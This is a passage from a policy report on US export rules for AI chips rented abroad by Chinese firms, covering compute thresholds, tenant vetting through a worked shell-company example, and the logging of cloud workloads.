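| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24 | about 4 months |
| EU systemic-risk mark | 10^25 | nearly 13 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| California frontier mark | 10^26 | 10 to 11 years |

These calculations can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same speed at this kind of arithmetic. The same training would take 757 chips about five months, a little longer than the table suggests because DeepSeek got less than 40 percent of the rated speed. It would cost about $5.6 million at the two dollars per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

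A Chinese company can therefore rent enough compute abroad without a licence to train a model like the one that surprised much of the industry at the end of 2024, but not enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

The threshold restricts running models more than these figures suggest. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its public service used about 1,800 H800s on average, and a rental at the threshold would have covered about two-fifths of that. A company with a popular chatbot and customers outside China would soon need a licence for its servers, even if it did all its training at home.

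### Why a fixed threshold loosens

A threshold written into a regulation stays the same while training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the compute a year later. Ninety days of computing at the threshold *t* years after 2026 would achieve as much as 2.3 × 10^24 × 6^*t* operations with 2026 methods.

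On that trend, a threshold-sized rental passes the equivalent of 10^25 operations after about ten months, in September 2027, and 10^26 around the end of 2028. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, it passes 10^25 after 16 months. At the sixfold rate, BIS would have to cut the threshold to 2,000,000 TPP after one year and about 333,000 TPP after two to hold the achievable level of ability constant. The lower threshold equals 21 H100s, the size of a good-sized university cluster.

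Legal thresholds based on training operations have the same problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10^26 would not have covered those models.

Lower precision loosens the threshold too. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the length gets the same score. A developer that can train in 8-bit arithmetic gets up to twice as many operations from the same TPP as in 16-bit, and up to four times as many in 4-bit. Better chips do not loosen the threshold much, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

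Whether the compute threshold should fall over time depends on the purpose of the rule. BIS justifies the rule mainly by what advanced models could do, such as helping to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. If a certain level of ability is dangerous, the threshold has to fall as reaching that level takes less compute. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, the threshold could stay where it is or even rise, since American developers also benefit from better methods and have far more chips. A regulator trying to prevent dangerous abilities would eventually have to license clusters of a few dozen chips, and there are far too many of those to license. A yearly review of the threshold would at least force BIS to choose between the two aims.

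### Capacity or operations

TPP measures how fast the rented chips can work, not how much work they do. A tenant that rents 10,000 H100s for a week does about as much computing as one that rents 757 for 90 days, but only the first is over the threshold. The second could keep its chips for three years, reach about 2.8 × 10^25 operations and still need no licence.

A threshold in operations would treat the two tenants alike, but it would be hard to apply in advance. The provider knows on the first day how many chips a contract includes, but the number of operations depends on how long and how efficiently the tenant uses them. A rule would also have to specify which operations to count together. If a developer runs forty experiments of 5 × 10^23 operations each and then trains a model using what it learned, counting only the last run could miss most of the computing, while a rule that adds up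 everything could also combine forty unrelated student projects. Outsiders are also poor judges of the total. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high.

Capacity is the better trigger for a licence because both sides can see it in the contract. Adding a limit on chip-hours would cover small rentals that run for a long time. Renting 757 H100s for 90 days comes to about 1.6 million chip-hours, and providers already meter chip-hours.

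### Counting by site, provider or customer

A provider could keep 700 H100s for the same Chinese tenant at each of three sites. Each site would be under the threshold, but the total would be about 33 million TPP. To prevent this, the rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

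Counting linked sites together makes technical sense for training, which is much harder to spread over sites that are not closely connected. It makes less sense for experiments or for running finished models, which a tenant can easily divide between separate sites. The effect also depends heavily on how BIS interprets "linked". Large cloud companies routinely copy data and move workloads between regions. If that counts as linking, a global provider's Chinese customers in Tokyo, Frankfurt and São Paulo could all count towards one total, while a smaller company with three unconnected buildings would get three allowances. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so might limit a provider's exposure, or it might just multiply its allowance.

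It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. In the preamble, BIS refers in one place to supplying compute to "companies" from embargoed countries and in another to supplying it to "an entity". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Together they have 15.8 million TPP, but each has less than a seventh of the threshold. If BIS adds their use together, the provider needs a licence even though each customer poses little risk. If it doesn't, a large company could rent through ten small ones that it secretly controls.

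Counting by provider would put all of a company's sites into one total, so there would be no dispute over which sites are linked. But it would penalise large providers with many small customers, and a tenant could still get a new allowance by going to a second provider.

In principle, a threshold should apply to a customer's total across all providers, since that total determines what the customer can train. But each provider knows only its own share. If Tencent rented 500 H100s from each of four companies, each company could truthfully report that Tencent was below the threshold, and only an agency that received reports from all four could add them up. That agency would also have to know which customers belong to the same parent company.

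The AI Diffusion Rule avoided these difficulties by counting chips as they were shipped. It allotted each country in its middle tier 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie. For some shipments above 253 million TPP, according to JD Supra, BIS had to receive the recipient's promises about onward transfers and rental access before the export. An exporter could calculate both figures from its own orders. The rental threshold is better targeted but depends on facts the exporter does not have.

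### Chips that are already abroad

If the company in Osaka that bought 2,000 chips before it had tenants later rents half of them to a firm in Shenzhen, it needs a licence, because the rule treats the new use as a transfer. This holds even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original export. BIS places the duty on the owner, the data centre operator or whoever else makes the transfer, so the parties in a long rental chain have to work out among themselves who applies for the licence.

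A provider can also come to need a licence for an existing tenant. A Chinese tenant with 700 H100s might ask for another hundred, or a Beijing company might buy a Singaporean tenant with 2,000, changing its ultimate parent even though its engineers carry on with the same work. Providers will need contracts that require tenants to report such changes and allow the provider to reduce or suspend service until a licence is granted.

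The rule still covers chips that are built into a foreign product. The EAR normally don't apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small share of its value, usually 25 percent or less. This allowance, known as *de minimis*, depends on American content, not the amount of compute. Morrison Foerster says companies can't rely on it when they know the chips are going to a covered use. AI chips already make up much of the price of an AI server, so losing the allowance probably matters most for larger products, such as a complete data centre sold in shipping containers.

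The 90-day period for providers that were already over the threshold runs from the day the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), so it ends on 17 February 2027. This leaves little time, because the EAR generally allow the US government up to 90 days to decide on an application, not counting any wait for more information from the applicant. A provider that spent a month studying the rule before applying could miss the deadline even if it did everything correctly.

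Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the method of adding up sites as topics to raise. BIS would then have about four weeks to make changes before the deadline for existing providers. Some providers will have to apply for licences, or drop their Chinese tenants, before they know the final threshold.

### The exception for recommender systems

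No licence is needed for compute that runs "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products a shopper sees or the next video in a feed. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, is built around one, and to Chinese online retailers with customers abroad.

The exemption for recommendation systems covers only compute used exclusively for that purpose, and only if the reporting requirements are met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The word "exclusively" matters because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model at different times. Suppose a tenant has 5,000 H100s for recommendations and another 500 for a chatbot. If the two groups are separate, the 5,000 are exempt and the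 500 fall below the threshold. If the tenant moves jobs freely between them, none of the 5,500 is used exclusively for recommendations, and the provider needs a licence for all of them.

The boundary is also getting harder to draw. In 2025 the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, a recommender that generates its suggestions with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Someone who saw only how busy the chips were might not be able to tell it from a chatbot. An exception based on what the tenant is doing therefore needs better records than one based on how many chips it has, and a provider that never looks at its tenants' work has to rely on what they report.

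### Five countries with a separate licence requirement

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who the tenants are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. There is no minimum amount, so a university in São Paulo needs a licence for a single server.

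Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as monthly reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever supplies the chips must file these reports. BIS describes the exemption as applying only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence unless it knows they will serve a large Chinese tenant.

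The two requirements, together with the older rule on purchases by Chinese companies, give the following results for new chips.

| Who is buying, and where | Who will use the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese provider in Osaka | Japanese tenants | No |
| Japanese provider in Osaka | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Malaysian provider in Johor | Malaysian tenants | Yes, because of the country |
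| American provider in Johor | Malaysian tenants | No, but monthly reports |
| American provider in Johor | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka | The subsidiary itself | Yes, for any number of chips |
| American provider in Virginia | A Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s | Probably not |

For a Malaysian provider, the licence required because of its country may matter more than the one required because of its tenant. BIS can use the country licence to question the provider before any chips arrive and to set conditions on who may use them, even if the provider claims to have no Chinese customers. A provider in Osaka faces no such questions unless its supplier has reason to suspect something.

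The Virginia rental is the largest one that the rule does not cover, and rentals of this kind already happen. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres, and that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both the Biden and Trump administrations.

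## Vetting tenants

The November 2026 rule depends on knowing where a tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider vetting a tenant collects and verifies its identity, traces its owners, screens the names against government lists, asks what the compute is for and assigns a risk level. The provider checks again when something changes, and refuses or reports tenants it cannot clear. Banks follow much the same procedure under anti-money-laundering laws.

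### The procedure, tried on one tenant

Suppose a company registered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year. A provider in Osaka owns the chips and rents them to a reseller in Tokyo, which signs the contract with the Singapore company. The company's only director is a nominee, a local resident whom an agency supplies for a fee. Its declared owner is a Canadian in Vancouver, who has privately agreed to hold the shares for an AI developer in Hangzhou. The order comes to about 36 million TPP, three times the licensing threshold, so it needs a US licence if the parties know that the developer is behind it. At an assumed three dollars per chip-hour, the order is worth about $26 million.

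Vetting starts with a form on which a company gives its registered name and number, address, directors, means of payment and the places from which its staff will log in. Cloud companies have often asked for much less. They normally required an email address and a payment method, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed customer rule for American providers. The form covers only the party that signs it. The Osaka provider's file describes a reputable reseller in Tokyo, and only the reseller knows about the Singapore company. The reseller's file shows that the Singapore company is eight months old and shares its address with hundreds of others.

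Next the reseller compares the answers with evidence the tenant does not control, such as the company register, a passport and a bank's confirmation of the account. This catches invented companies and stolen identities. The Singapore company passes because it exists and its director is a real person. Singapore requires every company to have at least one resident director, so foreign owners commonly hire a nominee, which is not by itself a sign of wrongdoing.

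The reseller then traces the company's ownership back to individual people, usually with an ownership chart backed by share registers. American rules generally cover anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Five partners with 20 percent each fall below that threshold, and documents rarely prove who has control. Here the chart shows that the director owns nothing and the Canadian owns everything, but it doesn't show their private agreement, which nobody has filed. Singapore collects the names of the people who control its companies, but the register is not public and contains only what companies declare.

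Firms that set up companies are supposed to check their customers, and many don't. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of such firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents.

Screening compares the names with official lists, such as the Entity List of companies that need a licence for American goods and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people. Software does this in seconds. It can miss a name that has several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and it will miss a company too new for any list. It finds no match for the Singapore company, its director or its declared owner. The November rule covers any company with a Chinese headquarters, but most of those are on no list, so screening might find no match for the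 developer in Hangzhou either.

The Singapore company states that it will build shopping assistants for retailers in Southeast Asia. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warn that providers can collect such statements but have trouble verifying them. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest starting from what the provider already knows, such as the number of chips and how closely the customer wants them networked. The Singapore company wants all 1,000 chips in one tightly connected cluster, which suits training a large model better than answering shoppers' questions. It also has three employees and no earlier product. The reseller now has its first real reason for doubt, although many honest start-ups are also young and small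 and want chips quickly.

The reseller then uses this information to decide how much more checking the tenant needs. A new company with a hired director, an unexplained $26 million and an oversized order belongs in the highest risk tier. The reseller would ask it for audited accounts, proof of where the owner's money comes from, and a conversation with the engineers who will use the chips. The Canadian will struggle to explain the money and find it even harder to produce the engineers. But the reseller has to set the tier honestly, and it may lose its largest contract of the year by doing so. Scoring can also flag innocent tenants. A nervous sales manager who treats a Chinese surname as a risk factor would flag most of Singapore's population and still miss the Canadian.

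The contract should require a tenant that passes vetting to report changes in ownership, and the reseller should repeat the checks every year and whenever the order grows. If a company in Hong Kong starts paying the invoices, or engineers log in from Hangzhou, the reseller should vet the tenant again. A careful tenant can avoid these signs by paying from the same account every time and routing its logins through a server in Singapore, so that the reseller sees only that server's internet address.

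After vetting a tenant, the reseller can refuse it, suspend it, or tell the provider so that someone applies for a licence. A refused tenant can try another reseller with a more convincing story. Egan and Heim want providers to warn each other about such attempts, but American competition law may limit what rivals can share. They ask the government for guidance and point to a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing their full lists. The Tokyo reseller also has no obvious office to report to, because Japanese export law probably does not cover the rental.

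Every document in this case is genuine, so checking them reveals nothing wrong. The warning sign is that the tenant's order doesn't fit its size. Requiring someone to consider large orders carefully would therefore improve vetting more than lengthening the form.

### The 2024 proposal for American providers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would mainly have required every American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider, and every American reseller, to run a written "customer identification program". Its definition of IaaS included free trials, shared and dedicated machines, and proxy services. The department left out foreign subsidiaries of American companies after commenters argued that covering them would exceed the president's order. A Singapore subsidiary of an American cloud company would therefore have had no duties of its own unless it counted as a reseller of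 its parent's service.

Before opening an account for a foreign company, the provider would have had to collect:

- its name, including every name under which it does business
- its principal place of business, the country under whose law it is organised, and the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
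- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as any individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have had to identify and verify each owner in the same way as the customer. Identifying individuals is not quite sufficient for the November 2026 rule, because the licence requirement depends on where a parent company has its head office. For a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company with no dominant shareholder, a provider could have filled in every field with executives' names without recording the parent.

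The rule would have let providers verify customers with documents or by other methods, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Each programme would have had to state when the provider would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks were pending, and when the provider would close an account it could not verify. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners, and providers would have had to recheck the information periodically. The rest of the rule would not have applied if the customer and all its owners were American. Because this exemption gave dishonest tenants a reason to pose as American, providers would also have had to check such claims.

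The provider had to keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The records had to include the identifying information, the documents the provider relied on, the results of its checks and how it resolved any discrepancy. For a compute contract of five to seven years, the two-year period would have started only at the end.

Foreign resellers came under the rule through their American suppliers. An American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran programmes of the same standard, and it had to give the department a copy of any reseller's programme within ten calendar days of a request. If it had evidence that a reseller was not checking its customers, it had to take steps to close the account, and it had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. If the provider in Osaka were American, the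 Tokyo reseller would have had to record the Singapore company and its declared owner. It is less clear who would have checked the tenants of a second reseller further down the chain.

Each year the provider would have certified to the department that its programme met the rule and had been updated for new services and threats. The filing would also have included the number of its customers, a list of all its foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts it had not verified, with a date for closing each one. The reseller list might have been the most useful part for controlling compute. The department admitted that it could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat the number as confidential business information.

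The Commerce Secretary could exempt a provider from the identification duties if she accepted its programme for preventing abuse. The programme had to include watching accounts for warning signs, training staff, overseeing resellers and getting senior management's approval. Joining a group of companies that share data on threats, and helping law enforcement, counted in the provider's favour. The Secretary could withdraw the exemption at any time, and it did not remove the separate duty to report large AI training runs. The exemption makes sense for preventing hacking, the original concern, but little sense for controlling who rents AI chips, because a provider can be excellent at spotting cyberattacks without ever checking who owns a Singapore company that rents its chips.

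The proposal also let the Secretary impose "special measures", which are bans or conditions on accounts. These could apply to particular foreign persons found to use or resell American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or to a whole country where a significant number of people did so. A measure could last up to 365 days, and the Secretary could extend it. The draft text gave providers at least 180 days before they had to act, long enough for a tenant to complete two 90-day training runs.

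*Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, gives the maximum civil penalty as $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. Wilful violators risked up to 20 years in prison.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but still had not issued a final rule nearly six years after President Trump signed the 2021 order that called for one. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted in a version based on a copy from March 2025.

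### Who must check whom

The export rules reach tenants indirectly, through the companies that sell the chips. On 13 May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags for exporters of advanced chips. One is a buyer that rents chips out and "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, which suggests that they are going somewhere else.

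Crowell & Moring explain that an exporter that notices a red flag should investigate and resolve it before going ahead. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that the guidance also covers checks on a buyer's incorporation date and ownership structure. The date is easy to check and useful, because a company founded after the chip controls began in October 2022 may exist to get around them. The eight-month-old Singapore company would stand out. But the exporter is checking the Osaka provider, which can resolve the red flag about users with a one-sentence statement, whether or not it has looked into its tenants.

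The May 2025 guidance was not an official rule, but the law firm A&O Shearman noted that poor diligence might lead to heavier penalties. BIS also warned in a policy statement that foreign companies could be put on the Entity List for training AI models that could support weapons programmes or military intelligence in embargoed countries, even if, as Hughes Hubbard pointed out, they had broken no rule. Being listed could put a provider that depends on renting out American chips out of business.

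In November 2026 BIS turned the advice into a duty and extended it to data centres. Data centres are better placed than exporters to carry out this duty, because they deal with the tenant, or at least with the reseller. The rule covers indirect access, so the Osaka provider must now also find out who is using its computing power through the Tokyo reseller.

The duty to look for owners in embargoed countries sets no minimum stake. Read literally, it would require a provider to search for a Shanghai investor with a few shares in a listed German tenant. Providers will probably set their own cut-off and hope that BIS accepts it. They could sensibly record every Chinese stake they find but investigate further only when it is large or carries a board seat.

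The January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users as a condition of the exporter's licence. BIS can examine the applicant's list of intended remote users before any chip ships. After that, BIS depends on a company such as Alibaba to vet its cloud customers for the US government, under Chinese law and in buildings that American officials can't easily visit. BIS's main means of pressure is its decision on whether to grant the next licence.

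| Measure | Who checks | Whom | How far down the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal (never final) | American providers and resellers, and their foreign resellers | Every foreign customer and its beneficial owners | To the foreign reseller's customers |
| May 2025 red flags (guidance) | Chip exporters | The buyer of the chips | To the provider's users, on the provider's word |
| January 2026 H200 policy (licence condition) | The exporter, then the Chinese recipient | The recipient's customers | To remote users |
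| November 2026 rule (in force) | Data centres and chip exporters | Customers, with any ownership or control from embargoed countries | To tenants with indirect access |
| Egan and Heim (proposal) | Compute providers | Customers above a compute threshold, their owners and key staff | To sub-tenants where relevant |

### Vetting only the largest customers

Egan and Heim would vet only a few customers, but more thoroughly than the 2024 proposal, which would have lightly checked every foreign customer. Their vetting applies once a customer's total computing reaches a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold when they wrote. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer at that level can afford to comply.

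The provider would collect much more information about these customers, including proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. For each owner and key member of staff, it would record aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. It would also ask about sub-tenants, keep records of the customers it refused, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile might include an unclear source of funds, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need.

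Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because AI developers tend to use either very little compute or a lot. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. For customers whose use grows gradually, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

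The threshold would allow much more thorough checks for the same money. In the Commerce Department's highest cost estimate, 1,837 firms each open 1,000 accounts a year for foreign customers, and a manager spends about 20 minutes checking each one. Those 1.8 million checks would cost $71.5 million a year. If 500 customers worldwide rented enough compute to matter, the same money would pay for a $143,000 investigation of each one. Twenty minutes is enough to check a passport but not to find a private agreement in Vancouver. With so few customers, government investigators could also make their own spot checks, as Egan and Heim suggest.

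A threshold would have defeated the original purpose of the 2024 proposal, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for everyone and full checks for the largest users.

Egan and Heim's original threshold is too high for the November 2026 rule. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly nine times what a rental at the rule's threshold can do in 90 days. A tenant could therefore need a licence long before the full checks began. Vetting has to start below the licensing threshold, since a provider can't know which growing customers will need a licence until it knows who they are. With Egan and Heim's warning levels, the provider would take notice at 167 B200s and again at 267, before the licence requirement begins at 334.

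### What banks' checks cost and catch

Egan and Heim took their model from banking, where customer checks are expensive. They cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. This spending covers much more than identifying customers, including continuous monitoring of payments.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze probably around 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The figure is old and rough, and it leaves out criminals whom bank checks deterred from using a bank at all, but such a low share is hard to call a success.

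Banks also largely ignored the rules until they faced penalties. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting then rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money into smaller amounts, which is known as structuring and is now a crime. A developer could split its chip rentals in the same way.

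Shell companies have long been a problem for bank regulators. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement to report beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. The Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States and intends to make the narrower rule final, according to Debevoise's *Treasury’s 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). A provider trying to find out who owns a Delaware shell company will therefore get less help than Egan and Heim hoped.

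The 0.2 percent is a poor forecast for compute, though. A large bank has millions of customers, and a launderer's deposit can look like anyone else's. An order for 1,000 B200s stands out, and the provider can ask questions during months of contract talks. In the Singapore case, a $50,000 investigation would cost about 0.2 percent of the first year's revenue. Laundered money may also be gone within minutes, whereas a provider that discovers the truth about a customer in the fourth month can still stop the training run.

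Other differences help the evader. A provider often can't see what its tenant is running, whereas a bank sees each payment. A provider that has filled a building for one tenant could go bankrupt if that tenant left, while a bank hardly notices the loss of one customer. Banks also have international support that compute providers lack. Egan and Heim describe a network of 166 national financial intelligence units, and an intergovernmental body that sets common standards and names countries with weak safeguards. Because compute providers' customers are few and large, missing one matters more. A single tenant with 36,000 B200s accounts for a sizeable share of all the compute that Chinese firms are known to rent.

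### Providers' objections

Providers raised most of their objections before the 2024 proposal appeared. The Commerce Department had asked for comments in 2021, and the Bureau of Industry and Security summarised and answered the 21 responses in the proposal.

Most commenters worried about cost. The department estimated that the whole industry would pay between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide because the department did not know how many firms resell cloud services. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably sell no IaaS.

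The estimates per firm are more informative. They add up to about $22,000 in the first year for a firm with 100 new foreign accounts and no foreign resellers. A firm with 1,000 new accounts, foreign resellers and frequent updates to its programme would pay about $120,000. But 1,000 accounts is very few for Amazon or Microsoft. At the department's figure of $39 per account, a company that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on those checks alone. This is a good argument against vetting everyone, but not much of a reason to avoid vetting a few hundred renters of large clusters.

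The department asked whether small resellers would struggle to comply. It decided against exempting small firms because attackers could then work through them. Instead, it would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme. For AI compute, firm size is the wrong measure, since a company with thirty employees can own ten thousand chips. An exemption based on the number of chips a firm rents out would spare firms with only a few dozen and still cover that company.

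Commenters disagreed about privacy. Some feared a conflict with the European Union's data protection law or California's. Others wanted more disclosure, because the European law had made it harder for investigators to get data from the companies that register internet domains. The department answered that the information it wanted was either not protected or fell under an exception. That answer offers little help to providers that would have to defend the practice to a European regulator. The department also limited access to staff who needed the records, and it dropped national identity numbers because checking them would be too burdensome.

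The scheme kept its most intrusive item, a record of every internet address from which people use an account, with dates and times. Over several months, this record can show where a customer's employees work and travel. Egan and Heim would also collect home addresses and identity numbers, but only from the owners and senior staff of companies that spend millions on compute. Neither scheme requires the provider to read a customer's code or data.

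Some commenters thought vetting tenants was pointless because skilled attackers would get past any identity check. They are probably right about a hacker who needs one server for a weekend. But a developer that needs 1,000 chips for a year has to keep up its false identity through contract talks, monthly invoices and technical support calls, and after one slip it could lose the cluster in the middle of a training run.

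## Logging and reporting what tenants do

Identity checks mostly test what a tenant says before it gets the chips. Once it has them, the provider can compare what it said with what it does. If the Singapore company that asked for 1,000 B200s to build shopping assistants instead spends ten weeks training one large model, the provider's meters and billing software will show the difference without anyone opening the company's files.

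*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues for using such records. According to the paper, cloud providers already have most of the information they need to estimate what type of work a customer is running, such as large-scale training (workload classification), and how much computing the job has used (compute accounting). Compute accounting is much easier, because providers already do a version of it to bill customers.

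### What a provider can see

The contract and invoices give the number of chips, their type and the length of the rental, which together limit what the tenant can train. In 90 days, 1,000 B200s can do about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly twice what training DeepSeek-V3 took. The invoices don't show whether the tenant trained anything. A tenant can't easily falsify them, since the provider writes them and wants to be paid. The tenant and provider could falsify them together, most easily if they belong to the same corporate group and neither really has to pay the other.

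Access logs show when someone signed in, from which internet address, and which machines they started or stopped. They help identify the tenant but reveal little about whether the tenant is training a model, because a training job and a chatbot can both run for days without a login. The tenant can also disguise the location of each login.

The software that assigns machines to tenants also records which chips each tenant had and when. This is probably the most useful record for its cost. A tenant that holds 1,000 chips in one closely networked block and keeps them all busy for ten weeks is probably training something large, whereas a service for the public usually has busy and quiet hours. A tenant can make this pattern harder to see by spreading its order over several accounts, but only the provider can alter the record. In colocation, the tenant's own software assigns the machines, so the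 building operator has no such record.

Network equipment counts the data moving between servers, even when the tenant encrypts it. During training, the chips exchange results at every step, so large amounts of data move inside the building while very little enters or leaves. The tenant may then download the finished model, which is about 700 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3. A tenant can obscure this pattern by adding meaningless traffic or training in a way that needs less communication. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) cut communication between groups of chips by a factor of 500 in experiments with small models.

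Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature and utilisation through a software library called NVML. An IaaS tenant usually controls the operating system on which that software runs, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that such readings "can be spoofed or replayed". The utilisation figure is also crude. It gives the share of time in which the chip was running anything, so a chip doing very little can show 100 percent.

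The provider or the building operator owns the meter on a rack's power supply, so the tenant can change its reading only by using more or less electricity. Training shows up clearly in the readings because thousands of chips work and pause in unison. Meta's engineers reported that while they trained Llama 3.1 405B, these pauses could change the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts.

The provider can falsify any of these records except those that someone else also keeps, such as the electricity company's bills and the server maker's sales records. If the provider's business depends on one Chinese tenant, its ability to falsify records weakens logging more than anything the tenant could do.

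### Choices in designing a log

A regulator first has to list the events that providers must record. For controlling compute, the list can be short: every time a provider assigns chips to a customer or takes them back, every change of end user, every new link between sites, and every change to the logging software. Software changes are included because switching off the log is the simplest way to cheat.

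Monthly totals can hide a breach of the US licensing threshold, which concerns how many chips a tenant has at one time. A tenant that uses 1,000 H100s for one day and none for the other 29 averages 33 over the month, although it was well over the limit of 757 on that day. Recording the daily peak would catch this. Much more detailed records soon become too large to manage. Recording each chip's average power every minute takes about six megabytes a day for 1,000 chips, but taking ten million readings a second, the rate used in one recent experiment, would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day for each chip.

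Providers should keep records for as long as the government can still bring a case. The EAR generally require companies to keep records for five years. Since March 2025, the US Treasury has required ten years for sanctions records, after Congress doubled the time limit for bringing sanctions cases. The retention period should start when the rental ends, since some contracts run for seven years. Providers can delete detailed readings much sooner. For example, a provider might keep minute-by-minute power data for 90 days and daily totals for five years.

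Someone also has to keep the log. Leaving it with the provider is cheapest, but the provider can alter it. If a government keeps all the logs, its database will show AI development around the world and be an obvious target for spies. An independent custodian would reduce both problems, but it would require a new institution that providers and governments trust.

Finally, whoever keeps the records can send them to the government routinely or only on request. American banks file about 20 million reports of large cash transactions a year, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that investigators had opened only about 5 percent of those from the previous decade. Far fewer customers rent large amounts of computing power. If there were 500 worldwide, monthly summaries would come to 6,000 a year, which a small office could read. Inspection on request exposes less information, but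 officials have to suspect someone before they ask.

American constitutional law also distinguishes keeping records from handing them over. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to object before a neutral official. The court did not question the duty to keep the registers. The most sensible combination seems to be routine summaries about the largest customers, with details available through requests that the provider can contest.

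A daily entry for the Singapore company might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 212 |
| Period | 3 March 2027, midnight to midnight |
| Site | Osaka 2, no linked sites |
| Contract customer | Reseller in Tokyo, no. 0417 |
| End user | Company in Singapore, no. 0093 |
| Chips assigned, daily peak | 1,000 B200s, or 36,000,000 TPP |
| Chip-hours | 23,740 used of 24,000 reserved |
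| Average power, from rack meters | 1.5 megawatts |
| Traffic between servers | 430 petabytes |
| Traffic with the outside | 2 gigabytes in, 1 gigabyte out |
| Declared purpose | Shopping assistants |
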